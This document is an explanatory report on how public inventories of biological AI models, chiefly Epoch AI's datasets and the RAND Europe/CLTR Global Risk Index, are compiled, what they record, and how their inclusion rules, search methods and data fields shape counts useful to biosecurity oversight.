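# Inventories of biological AI models: how they are built, what they record and how they serve oversight

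## Biological AI models and the lists that track them

A biological AI model is a trained machine-learning model that analyses, predicts or generates biological sequences, structures or functions. Researchers use these models to predict the shape of a protein, design enzymes and drug molecules, or estimate what a mutation does. Policy papers also call them biological tools or biological design tools. University groups build most of the publicly documented models and describe them in papers. No government keeps a full list. Public knowledge of how many models exist, how large they are and who can download them comes mostly from inventories, which are lists that researchers compile from public sources. Developers have no duty to report their models for these lists. The main inventories come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in machine learning, and from a collaboration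 between RAND Europe, the European arm of the American policy institute RAND, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

### From DNA to protein

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, or bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. The order of the bases is called the sequence. Because a sequence can be written as a string of letters, methods that computer scientists developed for text also work on it. A gene is a stretch of DNA that, in most cases, codes for a protein. To make the protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, a related molecule that has the base U where DNA has T. A molecular machine called the ribosome then reads the RNA three bases at a time. Each triplet, or codon, specifies one amino acid, which the ribosome adds to a growing chain. Twenty common amino acids make up most proteins. The finished chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely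 determines what the protein can do, such as digest sugar, bind to a virus or poison a cell.

DNA's four bases, read three at a time, form 64 codons for only 20 amino acids, so several codons can specify the same one (GCA and GCC both specify alanine). A computer can translate a coding stretch of DNA into its protein sequence, but because of this redundancy nobody can recover the original DNA from the protein alone. Protein sequences are plentiful because this translation is so easy. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, more than 95% of the 252 million entries in UniProtKB, a large public protein database, derive from DNA sequences. Experimentally measured structures are far rarer, because experimenters have to crystallise or freeze a protein before they can image it. The Protein Data Bank, the main archive of these structures, held about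 213,000 at the start of 2024. Researchers also have detailed knowledge of function for only a small share of known proteins, which is one reason so many models start from sequences alone.

### Weights, tokens and training compute

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the model an example with something missing, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole dataset, often billions of times. A model's size is usually measured by its number of weights, also called parameters. Most biological AI models have between tens of millions and a few billion.

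Models take in data as tokens. In a text model, a token is a word or a piece of one; in a protein model, it is usually a single amino acid, and in a genome model, often a single base. In early 2024, Epoch AI estimated that there were roughly 7 billion public protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids each, they would provide about 1.4 trillion tokens, while developers were training the leading text models on about 10 trillion.

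Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It rises with the number of parameters and tokens. One of the largest biological examples is xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap. Its developers trained it on a trillion tokens, using 768 specialised processors from January to June 2023. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about the scale of GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI had released three years earlier.

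After training, a model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Some developers let the public download the file, which is called releasing open weights. Others keep it and let users send queries through a website or a programming interface. The most common way to alter a model is fine-tuning, in which a researcher trains an existing base model further on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand enzymes with known activity. Because the new model starts from the patterns the base has already learned, it needs far less data and computing than a model trained from scratch. In the database that Epoch AI published in February 2026, about one model in five is a fine-tune of another.

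### Kinds of biological AI model

Developers reuse ESM-2 more often than any other base model, and 58 of the models in that database build on it. ESM-2 is a protein language model from Meta, trained to predict amino acids in proteins much as a text model predicts words. During training, some of the amino acids in a sequence are hidden, and the model assigns a probability to each of the 20 candidates at every hidden position. Nobody has to label the data, because the original sequence supplies the correct answers. Good predictions depend on patterns that evolution has left in protein sequences. For example, two positions far apart in the chain may touch in the folded protein and so tend to change together. A user can treat the probabilities as a rough score of whether a protein would tolerate a given mutation, or pass the model's internal representation of the sequence to another program.

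AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, is a structure predictor that takes an amino-acid sequence and outputs three-dimensional coordinates for the folded chain. Its developers trained it on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank and large collections of sequences. Much of the present interest in the field stems from its 2020 results at CASP, a recurring contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published.

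Genome models are trained on DNA, including the regions that do not code for proteins but control when genes are active. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has 40 billion parameters. It is trained to predict the next base in a stretch of DNA, so it can also extend a sequence or write a new one. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli*.

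Many other models do narrower jobs. Some design small drug molecules, some predict how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, and some estimate from a viral sequence how transmissible or drug-resistant the virus is. The categories overlap. For example, ESMFold is a structure predictor built on a protein language model, and Google DeepMind adapted AlphaFold 2 into AlphaMissense, which predicts whether changing a single amino acid will disrupt a human protein.

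A general chatbot runs on a large language model trained mostly on text and answers in words. It can explain a laboratory protocol or help to interpret a failed experiment, but it does not ordinarily compute a protein's coordinates. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) used this difference to draw an influential distinction between chatbots, which might lower the barriers for people with little expertise, and specialised biological models, which would extend what experts can do. The distinction has since become harder to maintain. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes AI agents that combine a general model with planning, memory and outside tools, which can include specialised biological models. There are also hybrids such as Meta's Galactica, a text model whose training data included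 protein and gene databases.

Definitions of biological AI models differ on whether general-purpose models count. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe "narrow but highly capable" tools trained on biological data, which excludes chatbots. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues include any model that can meaningfully manipulate substantial quantities of biological data, so a strong enough general-purpose model might qualify. Epoch AI's 2026 database lists the leading general-purpose language models alongside specialised biological ones.

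### Why governments care

The same biological AI model can be used for medicine or for harm. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape antibodies can help a laboratory choose a vaccine strain, but could also show someone which mutations to introduce. One that designs therapeutic proteins might also be used to design toxins. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025, quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, promises "nearly limitless potential in biology" but also warns of new routes to harmful pathogens. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and a brief that covers both the benefits and the risks. The size of the danger is disputed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no known case of anyone using a biological AI model to cause real-world harm.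 Pannu and colleagues listed examples of dangerous capabilities and judged that researchers had fully realised and validated only one of them, the generation of viral variants that evade immunity. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call the evidence on AI and biological weapons "limited and contested", but note that developers of general models have added safeguards as a precaution.

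### Who compiled the inventories

GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that biological AI models come from many more developers than the leading chatbots do, and that these research groups are spread over many jurisdictions. A government can learn about the leading chatbots by questioning a handful of companies, but someone has to search for the biological models.

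Epoch AI published its first biological dataset in January 2024. It listed nearly a hundred biological sequence models, which are trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein sequences, and described 30 of their training datasets. A US executive order issued three months earlier required reporting on the largest such models, and Epoch AI wanted to see which models the order would cover. Epoch AI named no funder in the write-up.

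Villalobos and Atanasov announced the expansion for Epoch AI in 2025. They reported more than 360 models, with new estimates of training compute and information on safeguards, the measures developers take against misuse. They meant it as a resource for researchers and policymakers. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity work, paid for it with a grant.

Epoch AI's separate February 2026 database, commissioned by Sentinel Bio, lists 1,196 models released since around September 2024, including types the earlier dataset did not cover, such as AI agents for biological research. Its compilers chose what to record in order to document safeguards and trace which models descend from which. A running total requires combining the two datasets, because the 2026 database starts where the earlier one ends, but they use different rules to select models.

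RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience produced the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. In a slide presentation, Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe gives its two objectives as surveying the current state of the art and providing a structured, repeatable way to assess the risk of individual tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports 1,131 tools from 76 countries, of which the team picked 57 of the most advanced for scoring. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that appears to draw on the same list, gives 1,107.) The index was meant to identify tools for close examination, whereas Epoch AI set out to describe a field. Epoch AI nevertheless adapted the index's categories for its 2026 database and started from search terms that the index's makers supplied. The International AI Safety Report's October 2025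 update also used the index's counts to chart the growth in biological tools.

RAND itself criticizes such assessments as "mostly static and descriptive". It plans to address this with the Risk Index Observatory, a platform that would continuously track new models and assess their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes plans for a public website with summaries, more detailed dashboards for trusted government audiences, and a calculator that developers can use to assess their own models. The observatory does not seem to have launched. A June 2026 entry in RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* listing describes it in the present tense, but in August RAND's project page still listed it as under development, and no launch announcement has surfaced since. The project page names no funder for the observatory or the index.

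### Inventories and mandatory registries

None of these inventories is a mandatory registry, an official list to which the law requires developers to report their models. The United States came nearest to having one for biology. The executive order of October 2023 covered any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10²³ operations, and any model at all above 10²⁶. Companies whose models exceeded either threshold had to tell the federal government about their development plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The reporting requirement ended when the next administration revoked the order in January 2025, as Pannu and colleagues recount. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that the country has no comprehensive federal system requiring review before deployment, outside audits or incident reports. In the European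 Union, the AI Act governs general-purpose models that pose systemic risk but exempts models used exclusively for scientific research, which probably excludes a good deal of academic biology.

The authority behind a registry can legally require developers to provide information about a model before its release, or about one that a company never plans to publish. The compilers of an inventory have only what developers chose to disclose. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into the models that biotech and pharmaceutical companies build in-house. A blank in its database is also ambiguous. If the database records no risk assessment, the developer may not have done one, or may have left it out of the paper.

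A registry holds only the models that its rules cover. When Epoch AI compared its first dataset with the US reporting threshold, it found only one model above the threshold that was trained mainly on biological sequences. That model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was built in China, where a US reporting duty would have had little force. More than a dozen others fell below the threshold by less than a factor of ten. An official register under the 2023 order might therefore have started with no biological models, when Epoch AI's voluntary list already had nearly a hundred.

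## Deciding what counts as a model and finding it

Epoch AI could list nearly a hundred models in early 2024 because, unlike the US executive order, it set no minimum on computing power. Before recording anything about a model, anyone who compiles an inventory also has to decide what kind of software qualifies, when two versions count as two models, and where to look. These choices help explain why Epoch AI's totals range from nearly a hundred to 1,196.

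### What qualifies

Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* sets four conditions for the dataset that began with the 2024 list and had grown to 368 models by June 2025:

- Reliable documentation must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning.
- The model must have a component that learns. This excludes programs such as BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, because people wrote its rules by hand.
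- The developers must have trained the model. A paper that proposes a design without experimental results does not count.
- The training must have used biological data directly and explicitly. Such data include sequences, molecular structures, measured properties such as pathogenicity, and data on cells, such as gene activity or images.

The condition about biological data sets no minimum share, so a model can qualify even if most of its training data was ordinary text. The model's purpose does not matter either, so a program that sorts cells into types qualifies, as does one that designs proteins. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) uses a narrower definition, borrowed from Sandbrink, under which a system must also be able to "help design new proteins or other biological agents". This would probably exclude the cell-sorting program. How many other models it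 would exclude depends on how strictly one reads "help". The paper counts AlphaFold 2 and AlphaMissense as design tools, although one predicts structures and the other predicts the effects of mutations. A stricter reader might count only programs like RFdiffusion, which generates new protein structures.

Epoch AI's documentation also appears to set a fifth condition. It describes a "notability" field as necessary for inclusion, and a model can qualify as notable by being highly cited or by improving on the state of the art. Yet only 45 of the 368 entries have a value in this field. The wording was probably carried over from Epoch AI's general database of notable models. Enforcing it for biology would have cut the dataset to about an eighth of its size.

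### Two sets of categories

Epoch AI defined the scope of its 2026 database with nine categories adapted from the Global Risk Index, which has eight. Zakaria lists those eight in her slides.

| Global Risk Index, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Protein engineering | Protein engineering |
| Small biomolecule design | Small biomolecule design |
| Viral vector design | Viral vector design |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Genetic modification and genome design |
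| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Immune system modelling and vaccine design |
| Pathogen property prediction | Pathogen properties and host–pathogen interaction (one category) |
| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | (same category as above) |
| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Biology research agents (a partial match) |
| No equivalent | Desk research agents |
| No equivalent | General-purpose models, including frontier LLMs |

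A viral vector is a virus modified to carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy. Research agents can operate other biological tools, while desk research agents review literature and suggest ideas.

Some models that met the 2025 conditions fall outside the 2026 categories. Epoch AI required a link to design in several categories. It excluded models that only interpret sequencing data or laboratory measurements of proteins, and simple models that screen drug molecules but cannot generate new ones. The cell-sorting program has no obvious place in the 2026 scheme unless its developers present it as a general foundation model. But the scheme admits agents and frontier LLMs that may never have been trained specifically on biological data.

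The size of each category also depends on how a user counts. Epoch AI gave every model one primary category and also recorded any others it could reasonably fit. Totals by primary category add up to the size of the database, but a user who wants every model relevant to proteins needs to search the additional categories too. Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss risks that arise when tools combine in new ways, and that specialised tools, biology foundation models and general AI are becoming harder to tell apart.

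### One model or several

Developers often release a model in several sizes. Meta released ESM-2 in six, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Under Epoch AI's 2026 instructions, each official variant that a paper defines gets its own entry, so a new model released this way would add six entries, though many biologists would call it one model. The 2025 documentation has no rule for sizes. It requires only a unique name, preferably the best-known one, so a compiler could enter the whole family once or each version separately.

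Both datasets count fine-tunes as models. Excluding the 253 fine-tunes in the 2026 database would reduce its total from 1,196 to 943. In the 2025 dataset, 60 of the 368 entries name a base model, and excluding them would leave 308. The smaller figures are more useful to a regulator who wants to know how many groups can train a large biological model from scratch, while the larger ones suit a regulator interested in how many specialised capabilities are in circulation. The 2026 instructions cover models that a paper "substantially" fine-tunes, but they do not specify how much further training makes a new model.

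Some papers describe a model without naming it, calling it only "our method" or "the proposed network". Epoch AI included these models in 2026 under the label "Unnamed model". Excluding them would have hidden work by groups that do not brand their software. But unnamed entries make duplicates harder to spot, because a compiler cannot use the model's name to match a preprint with its later journal version. The older dataset identifies each record by name, so a compiler would have to make up a name before entering an unnamed model.

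The two sets of rules differ most clearly on agents. PaperQA2, an agent for working with scientific papers, calls GPT-4 to do its reasoning. The 2025 rules exclude agents whose makers only write instructions and connect them to existing models, because those makers have trained nothing. In 2026 Epoch AI made agents a high priority and told the language model that read the papers to include systems that add biology-specific prompts to a chatbot. The category also includes agents that analyse the risks of biological AI. Epoch AI recorded which models an agent calls in a separate field from the one for fine-tunes, so users can at least tell agents from fine-tuned models.

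A chatbot may also be trained on protein data, as Meta's Galactica was. Llama-molinst-protein-7b is a general language model fine-tuned on instructions about protein structure and function. Both meet the 2025 condition on biological data. Epoch AI discussed both in its 2024 analysis and concluded that Galactica probably fell outside the executive order's lower threshold, because most of its training data was not biological.

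In 2026 Epoch AI went further and added frontier LLMs to its general-purpose category. Based on the shares of models with safeguards that Epoch AI reports, about 22 of the 1,196 models appear to be frontier LLMs, so they barely change the total. They affect some of the averages far more, because they make up over half of the models with any documented safeguard.

Together, these choices can change how many entries the same work produces. Suppose a laboratory publishes a protein model in three sizes, fine-tunes the largest to design enzymes, and builds an assistant that uses a commercial chatbot to search the enzyme literature. Under the 2026 instructions, this work produces five entries. The 2025 rules exclude the assistant, so they produce four entries, or two if the compiler treats the three sizes as one model. Someone who counts only model families trained from scratch would record one.

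### Gathering models by hand

For the 2024 dataset, Epoch AI drew on existing collections of models. It took popular protein language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It added the models compared in ProteinGym, which tests predictions of how mutations affect proteins, and some from the leaderboard of PEER, a broader test of protein understanding. Others came from a 2022 benchmark on protein function and from published surveys of protein language models. Epoch AI also included notable entries from the 2016 and 2018 CASP contests to show what the field looked like before AlphaFold 2.

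This is a quick way to find the models that specialists already discuss, but it favours certain kinds of model. Almost all of these sources concern proteins, so a DNA model was less likely to turn up. A model on a leaderboard has usually performed well enough for someone to test it, and one on Hugging Face is there because its developers chose to share it. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of models in the dataset had freely downloadable code and weights, though this may be partly because of where it looked.

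Epoch AI found models for its 2025 expansion mainly through a literature review. It also drew on the bibliographies of notable papers, well-known models from leading companies, and suggestions from contributors. In *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov say they prioritized recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. Epoch AI aimed to include the most historically relevant models and the significant releases of 2023 and 2024, but says it expects some important models to be missing.

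Other organisations build on this list. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, analyses 480 biological AI systems and describes Epoch AI's public dataset as essential to the work. The figure of 480 therefore appears to be a later count of the same collection, and it should not count as independent confirmation that the field contains roughly that many models.

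### From 34,000 papers to 1,196 models

In 2026 Epoch AI aimed to include every notable model and a broad share of the many lesser-known ones. It manually added the notable models it knew of and used an automated pipeline for the rest.

The pipeline began with keyword searches of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of academic papers, and ChemRxiv, a server for chemistry preprints. A typical query paired a biological phrase with a technical one. The protein engineering query, for example, matched papers that contained both a phrase such as "protein design" or "protein folding" and a term such as "deep learning". Epoch AI also searched OpenAlex by subject, which could catch papers that used different wording. After it merged the results and removed duplicates, about 34,000 papers remained.

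Most of these papers did not belong in the database. One query included "clinical outcome prediction", a phrase that could match hospital studies unrelated to vaccine design. Another included "toxicity prediction", a common topic in ordinary drug development. Epoch AI therefore gave each paper's title and abstract to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, with a description of what to include and examples of what to exclude. The model labelled each paper "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", and Epoch AI dropped only those labelled "No".

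Epoch AI then collected the full texts, downloading many automatically from the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv. Staff downloaded 478 of the other 643 papers by hand and left out the remaining 165, which had to be bought individually. A language model then screened the full papers for much the same purpose as before, this time including their methods and results.

For each paper that passed, Epoch AI used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to identify every eligible model and fill in the database fields. Epoch AI ran Gemini separately for general information, safeguards and categories, and asked it for exact quotations to support the values. This yielded 1,196 models.

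Researchers checked and corrected every field for only 72 of the 1,196 models, those that Epoch AI had designated as notable. A model could qualify if it had well-known creators, was published in *Nature* or *Science*, had a paper with over 100 citations, or had a code repository with more than 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub. Epoch AI could also add models at its discretion. The other 1,124 entries rely on AI annotation, except that any reported safeguards were checked manually. Whether the pipeline found the right models is a separate question from whether their records are accurate.

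### Recall, precision and the "Maybe" papers

Recall and precision measure how well a search works. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search finds, and precision is the share of the items it returns that are relevant. Improving one usually lowers the other.

Suppose that 100 papers in a batch of 1,000 describe an eligible model. If a filter passes only the 80 papers marked "Yes", and 72 of them are relevant, precision is 72 out of 80, or 90%, and recall is 72 out of 100, or 72%. If the filter also passes the "Maybe" papers, so that 200 go through and 95 are relevant, precision drops to 47.5% but recall rises to 95%.

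The second setting is better for an early stage because the full-text screen can remove the 105 irrelevant papers later but can't recover the 28 relevant ones that the stricter filter would have discarded. Epoch AI kept the "Maybe" papers because it judged that missing a relevant paper would be worse than screening some extra full texts.

Losses at each stage compound. In a hypothetical case where a keyword search catches 80% of the relevant papers and two screening stages each keep 95% of the relevant papers they receive, the final list contains only about 72% of them. Epoch AI's write-up gives no measured recall or precision for its search or its filters, so it is hard to say how complete the database is. To measure the filters, someone could read a random sample of the rejected papers and count the relevant ones. The keyword search would need a different test, such as checking it against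 a list of models that specialists had drawn up independently.

### How the Global Risk Index team searched

The Global Risk Index used three methods to find tools. Zakaria reports 890 from a literature search, 196 from asking experts and 45 from a targeted search, for a total of 1,131 unique tools. The index then identified 367 with potential frontier capabilities and selected 57 of them for detailed scoring.

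The experts made a large difference. The three figures add up to the number of unique tools, so each tool seems to be counted under only one method. If so, the literature search supplied 79% of the final list and the other methods supplied 21%. If all 1,131 tools belong on the list, the literature search's recall was at most 79%, and lower if all three methods missed some tools. Epoch AI's 2026 database may also miss models, because it depends on a literature search for everything except the notable models its staff already knew. The 79% figure does not transfer directly, however, because Epoch AI adjusted the keywords to find more papers and searched more than one index.

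The team chose the final 57 tools from the 1,131 to cover a range of tasks within each category, different types of tool and architecture, and different capabilities relevant to misuse. This makes sense for a team that wants to examine the advanced end of the field without scoring dozens of near-identical programs. But because the sample is not random, a percentage calculated from the 57 describes only those tools. If a quarter of them raise serious concern, the share in the full list may be different.

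### What the searches miss

All of these searches depend heavily on public documents, so they miss many of the models that companies build and use in-house. This gap could be important. Corporations are far more prominent among the 72 notable models in Epoch AI's 2026 database than in the database as a whole, so the companies that publish are behind many of the field's most visible models. Nobody can tell from an inventory how companies' unpublished models compare.

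Some models are public but have no paper. A developer might upload the weights to Hugging Face with a short description, or launch a website for paying customers. Epoch AI's 2024 search included Hugging Face, so it could have found models uploaded there. The 2026 pipeline looked for papers, so it would have missed both kinds unless staff already knew of them. For its Risk Index Observatory, RAND plans to run automated web searches, then use a language model to read technical descriptions and help decide which tools experts should review. In principle, this could find models that never appear in an academic index.

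The 165 papers that Epoch AI did not buy are a smaller gap. If each described one eligible model, the total would rise by about 14%. The true increase is probably lower, because the full-text screen would have rejected some of the papers, though a paper can contain several models.

The effects of language and wording are harder to assess. All the published keywords are in English. The United States and China together account for most of the models whose country Epoch AI could identify, and many Chinese researchers publish in English, but the keyword searches would probably miss a paper available only in Chinese. They might also miss an English paper that used unexpected terms. None of the keyword sets targets general-purpose biology models, and the phrases for protein engineering do not include "protein language model". Epoch AI relied on the subject search and its own staff to fill these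 gaps.

A team at a hackathon in April 2026 ran into several of these problems with Epoch AI's data when it tried to find out which laws in the United States and Britain apply to protein engineering models (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, 2026). The Global Risk Index does not name its 57 finalists, which the team took to be a precaution against misuse, so the team used two Epoch AI databases instead. One contained 361 protein engineering models, and the team assigned 103 of these to countries by hand, including 42 to the United States and 11 to Britain.

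They found that ProteinMPNN was missing. This widely used program takes a protein's backbone and proposes an amino-acid sequence that should fold into it. They also found three newer members of the RFdiffusion family in the protein engineering data, while Epoch AI's general database had only the original. The ESM models were absent from the protein engineering tools because Epoch AI classes them as general-purpose. The team concluded that broad registries undercount specialised protein tools.

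Release dates partly explain these absences. The 2026 database covers only models released since around September 2024, so ProteinMPNN, released in 2022, and the original RFdiffusion, released in 2023, fall outside its scope. Epoch AI meant the older dataset to include historically relevant models, so leaving out a program as important as ProteinMPNN would be a serious omission. But Manlangit and colleagues say only that ProteinMPNN is missing from "the EpochAI dataset", without specifying which of the two they mean. The absence of the newer RFdiffusion models from the general database also supports the team's conclusion, though one family of models is weak evidence for a claim about registries in general.

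The ESM problem comes from conflicting category rules. In its instructions, Epoch AI gives ESM as an example of a general-purpose model, but also says that a model focused on a single domain, "e.g., only proteins", belongs in that domain's category. ESM-2 is a protein model. A user who filters by primary category will miss any protein model filed under "general-purpose". Filtering by the field that lists every suitable category should recover at least some of them.

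Adding Epoch AI's two datasets together would not produce a reliable total, because at least one model appears in both. Villalobos and Atanasov mention ESM3, a successor to ESM-2, among the models in the 2025 dataset, and Epoch AI names it again in the 2026 database. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, announced ESM3 in June 2024, but the journal article appeared in January 2025. Epoch AI usually takes the publication date as the release date, which would explain how a model from before the cut-off entered the newer database. Anyone who combines the two would need to check for other duplicates.

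### Estimating what two lists both miss

Two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then count how many in a later catch are marked.

Suppose that two teams independently search for the same kind of model over the same period. All the numbers here are invented. Team A finds 600 models, Team B finds 500, and 300 appear on both lists. Team A therefore found 300 of Team B's 500 models, or 60%. If Team A also found about 60% of all models, its 600 imply a total of about 1,000. The general formula is:

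total ≈ (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ number on both lists

The two lists together contain 800 different models, which is 600 plus 500 minus the 300 that appear on both. About 200 models would therefore be missing from both lists.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the searches being independent. In practice, two teams will both tend to find the famous models and miss the obscure ones, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. Suppose the overlap rises from 300 to 400 for this reason. The formula now gives a total of 750, and the lists together contain 700, so only 50 models seem to be missing.

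Epoch AI's two datasets cannot be used in this way because they cover mostly different periods. Their overlap is small by design, so applying the formula would imply that both searches had missed almost every model. If the datasets had only ten models in common, the estimate would be about 44,000.

The totals for the Global Risk Index and Epoch AI's 2026 database are closer, at 1,131 and 1,196 entries, but this similarity means little. The index appeared in 2025 and has no September 2024 cut-off, while Epoch AI's search continued into 2026. The database also includes general-purpose models and frontier LLMs, for which the index has no category, and it may count each size of a model separately. The searches were not independent either, since Epoch AI started from keywords that the index's makers supplied.

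A fairer comparison would need the full list behind the index. A researcher could then keep only the models released between September 2024 and the end of the index's search, limit both lists to the categories they share, and merge different sizes of the same model. The overlap would probably still be too high because of the shared keywords, which would make the estimated total too low, so the estimate would be more useful as a minimum than as a best guess. The index's makers could try something similar with the data they already have, if they recorded how many of the experts' suggestions their literature search had already found.

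## Recording what a model does and what it was trained on

Once a model is on the list, the compiler has to record what it does and what data it was trained on. The paper's abstract usually states what the model does. The training data is harder to record, because most of what a model has learned can come from data that its own paper barely mentions.

### The task field

Epoch AI uses a flowchart to assign task labels in its 2025 dataset. The compiler follows every branch that applies to a model until each one ends in a specific task, then gives the model all of those labels. If a branch leads to a task that is new to the database, the compiler adds it to the flowchart. This keeps labels consistent across compilers. The task field is filled in for 366 of the 368 models.

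The label covers only what a model "is designed to perform", which in practice means the purpose its developers had in mind when they wrote the paper. In 2024 Epoch AI listed AlphaFold 2 under structure prediction, one of six groups of tasks, but its uses had already widened. AlphaFold-Multimer, an adaptation that predicts how several protein chains fit together, appeared in 2021, the same year as the AlphaFold 2 paper. AlphaMissense, which judges mutations, followed in 2023. The label still describes AlphaFold 2's original design accurately, but someone who searched the list for models relevant to mutations would not find it.

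Some models can take on new tasks without being rebuilt at all. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein language models to the same design as ESM-2 and then tested them on other jobs. To score a mutation, they hid the amino acid at that position and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the mutant and to the original:

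score = log p(mutant) − log p(original)

If a model gives the original a probability of 0.40 and the mutant 0.02 (invented numbers), the score is about −3, which suggests a harmful change. To predict which parts of a protein touch, the team fitted a simple statistical formula to the model's attention weights, using only 20 proteins. These weights are numbers that reflect how strongly the model links each pair of positions. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis lists contact prediction as a separate task group, so a user who relied on the label "protein language model" would have missed a use that takes very little extra work.

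A task label may also describe a model's training better than its use. In Epoch AI's documentation, for example, DNABERT, a model trained on the human genome, has the label "Protein or nucleotide language model". Its developers presented it as a way to find promoters (the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene) and other control sites. A search for promoter prediction would find DNABERT only if a compiler had added that label too.

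The 2026 database replaces the task field with categories, which depend even more on how developers describe their work. Under Epoch AI's instructions, a model that predicts the effects of mutations belongs to genome design "when used to guide editing". Two nearly identical models could therefore fall into different categories because one paper discusses gene editing and the other diagnosis.

A better record would keep the developers' stated purpose and add a dated list of uses that anyone has since demonstrated, with a source for each. Keeping it current would mean reading new papers about old models, which is a lot of work for a list of more than a thousand. Linking each model to the one it came from would take less work and partly solve the problem. AlphaMissense's entry, for example, would show the new task and link to AlphaFold 2. These links would still miss new uses of an unchanged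 model, such as scoring mutations with ESM-2.

### Names, sizes and units

The 2025 dataset has one field for the names of training datasets and another for their size. Compilers choose names from a standard list so that different spellings of the same database count as one. If developers used their own unreleased data, compilers enter "Unspecified Unreleased". A blank means only that nobody has filled in the field yet. Epoch AI has dataset names for 121 of the 368 models and sizes for 273, so for many models a user can see how much data the developers used but not which data.

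For the 2026 database, by contrast, Epoch AI told the language model that read the papers to leave the field blank if a paper did not describe its data. There was no separate value for unreleased data. Of the 1,196 models, 1,009 have some information about datasets.

The size field in the 2025 dataset counts the distinct data points that developers actually used. If they trained on half of a public database, only that half counts. The number of passes through the data, called epochs, goes in a separate field. For example, Maiwald and colleagues trained their unfiltered models on 49.5 million protein sequences, but the models processed about 315 billion tokens. At the average of 200 amino acids per protein that Epoch AI assumes, the sequences contain about 10 billion amino acids, so each model went through them roughly 30 times. Under the 2025 rules, the size would be 49.5 million sequences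 or 10 billion amino acids, because the 315 billion tokens include repeats. The 2026 database has a field for "tokens trained on", but its definition does not specify whether repeats count.

Units of dataset size also cause confusion. Under Epoch AI's guidance, compilers count images for image classification and words for language models, but the guidance has no row for biological sequences. For DNABERT, the documentation gives a size of 3 billion, which matches the number of bases in the human genome, while a compiler might enter a protein model by its number of sequences. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, for the open version of ESM3, lists several figures for a single training set: 2.78 billion natural proteins, 3.15 billion protein sequences once synthetic ones are added, and 771 billion tokens covering sequence, structure and function. The largest figure is 277 times the smallest.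 A dataset size recorded without a unit is close to useless for comparing models or for deciding whether a model's data is "primarily" biological in the legal sense.

### The main databases

Most names in the field refer to a few public databases. Epoch AI reported the sizes below for the start of 2024.

| Database | Contents | Entries | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBank | DNA sequences | 3.4 billion, with its European and Japanese partners | Translating DNA records produces most known protein sequences |
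| UniProtKB | Proteins with notes on function and origin | 252 million | A subset of UniParc |
| UniParc | Archive of protein sequences | 596 million | Contains UniProtKB |
| UniRef | Proteins grouped by similarity | 365 million | Draws on UniProtKB and UniParc |
| MGnify | Proteins inferred from environmental samples | 3 billion | Probably shares sequences with other environmental collections |
| Protein Data Bank (PDB) | Measured structures | 213,000 | Most of its proteins also have UniProt entries |
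| ChEMBL | Small molecules and their measured biological effects | Not in the 2024 survey | Its protein targets also have UniProt entries |
| GISAID | Influenza and coronavirus sequences | Not in the 2024 survey | Some laboratories submit the same genomes to GenBank |

UniProt is the collective name for the databases UniProtKB, UniParc and UniRef. UniRef50 groups proteins whose sequences are at least about 50% identical and uses one to represent each group, while UniRef90 uses a threshold of 90%. Developers like these versions because much of the training on the raw database would be on near-copies from heavily studied organisms.

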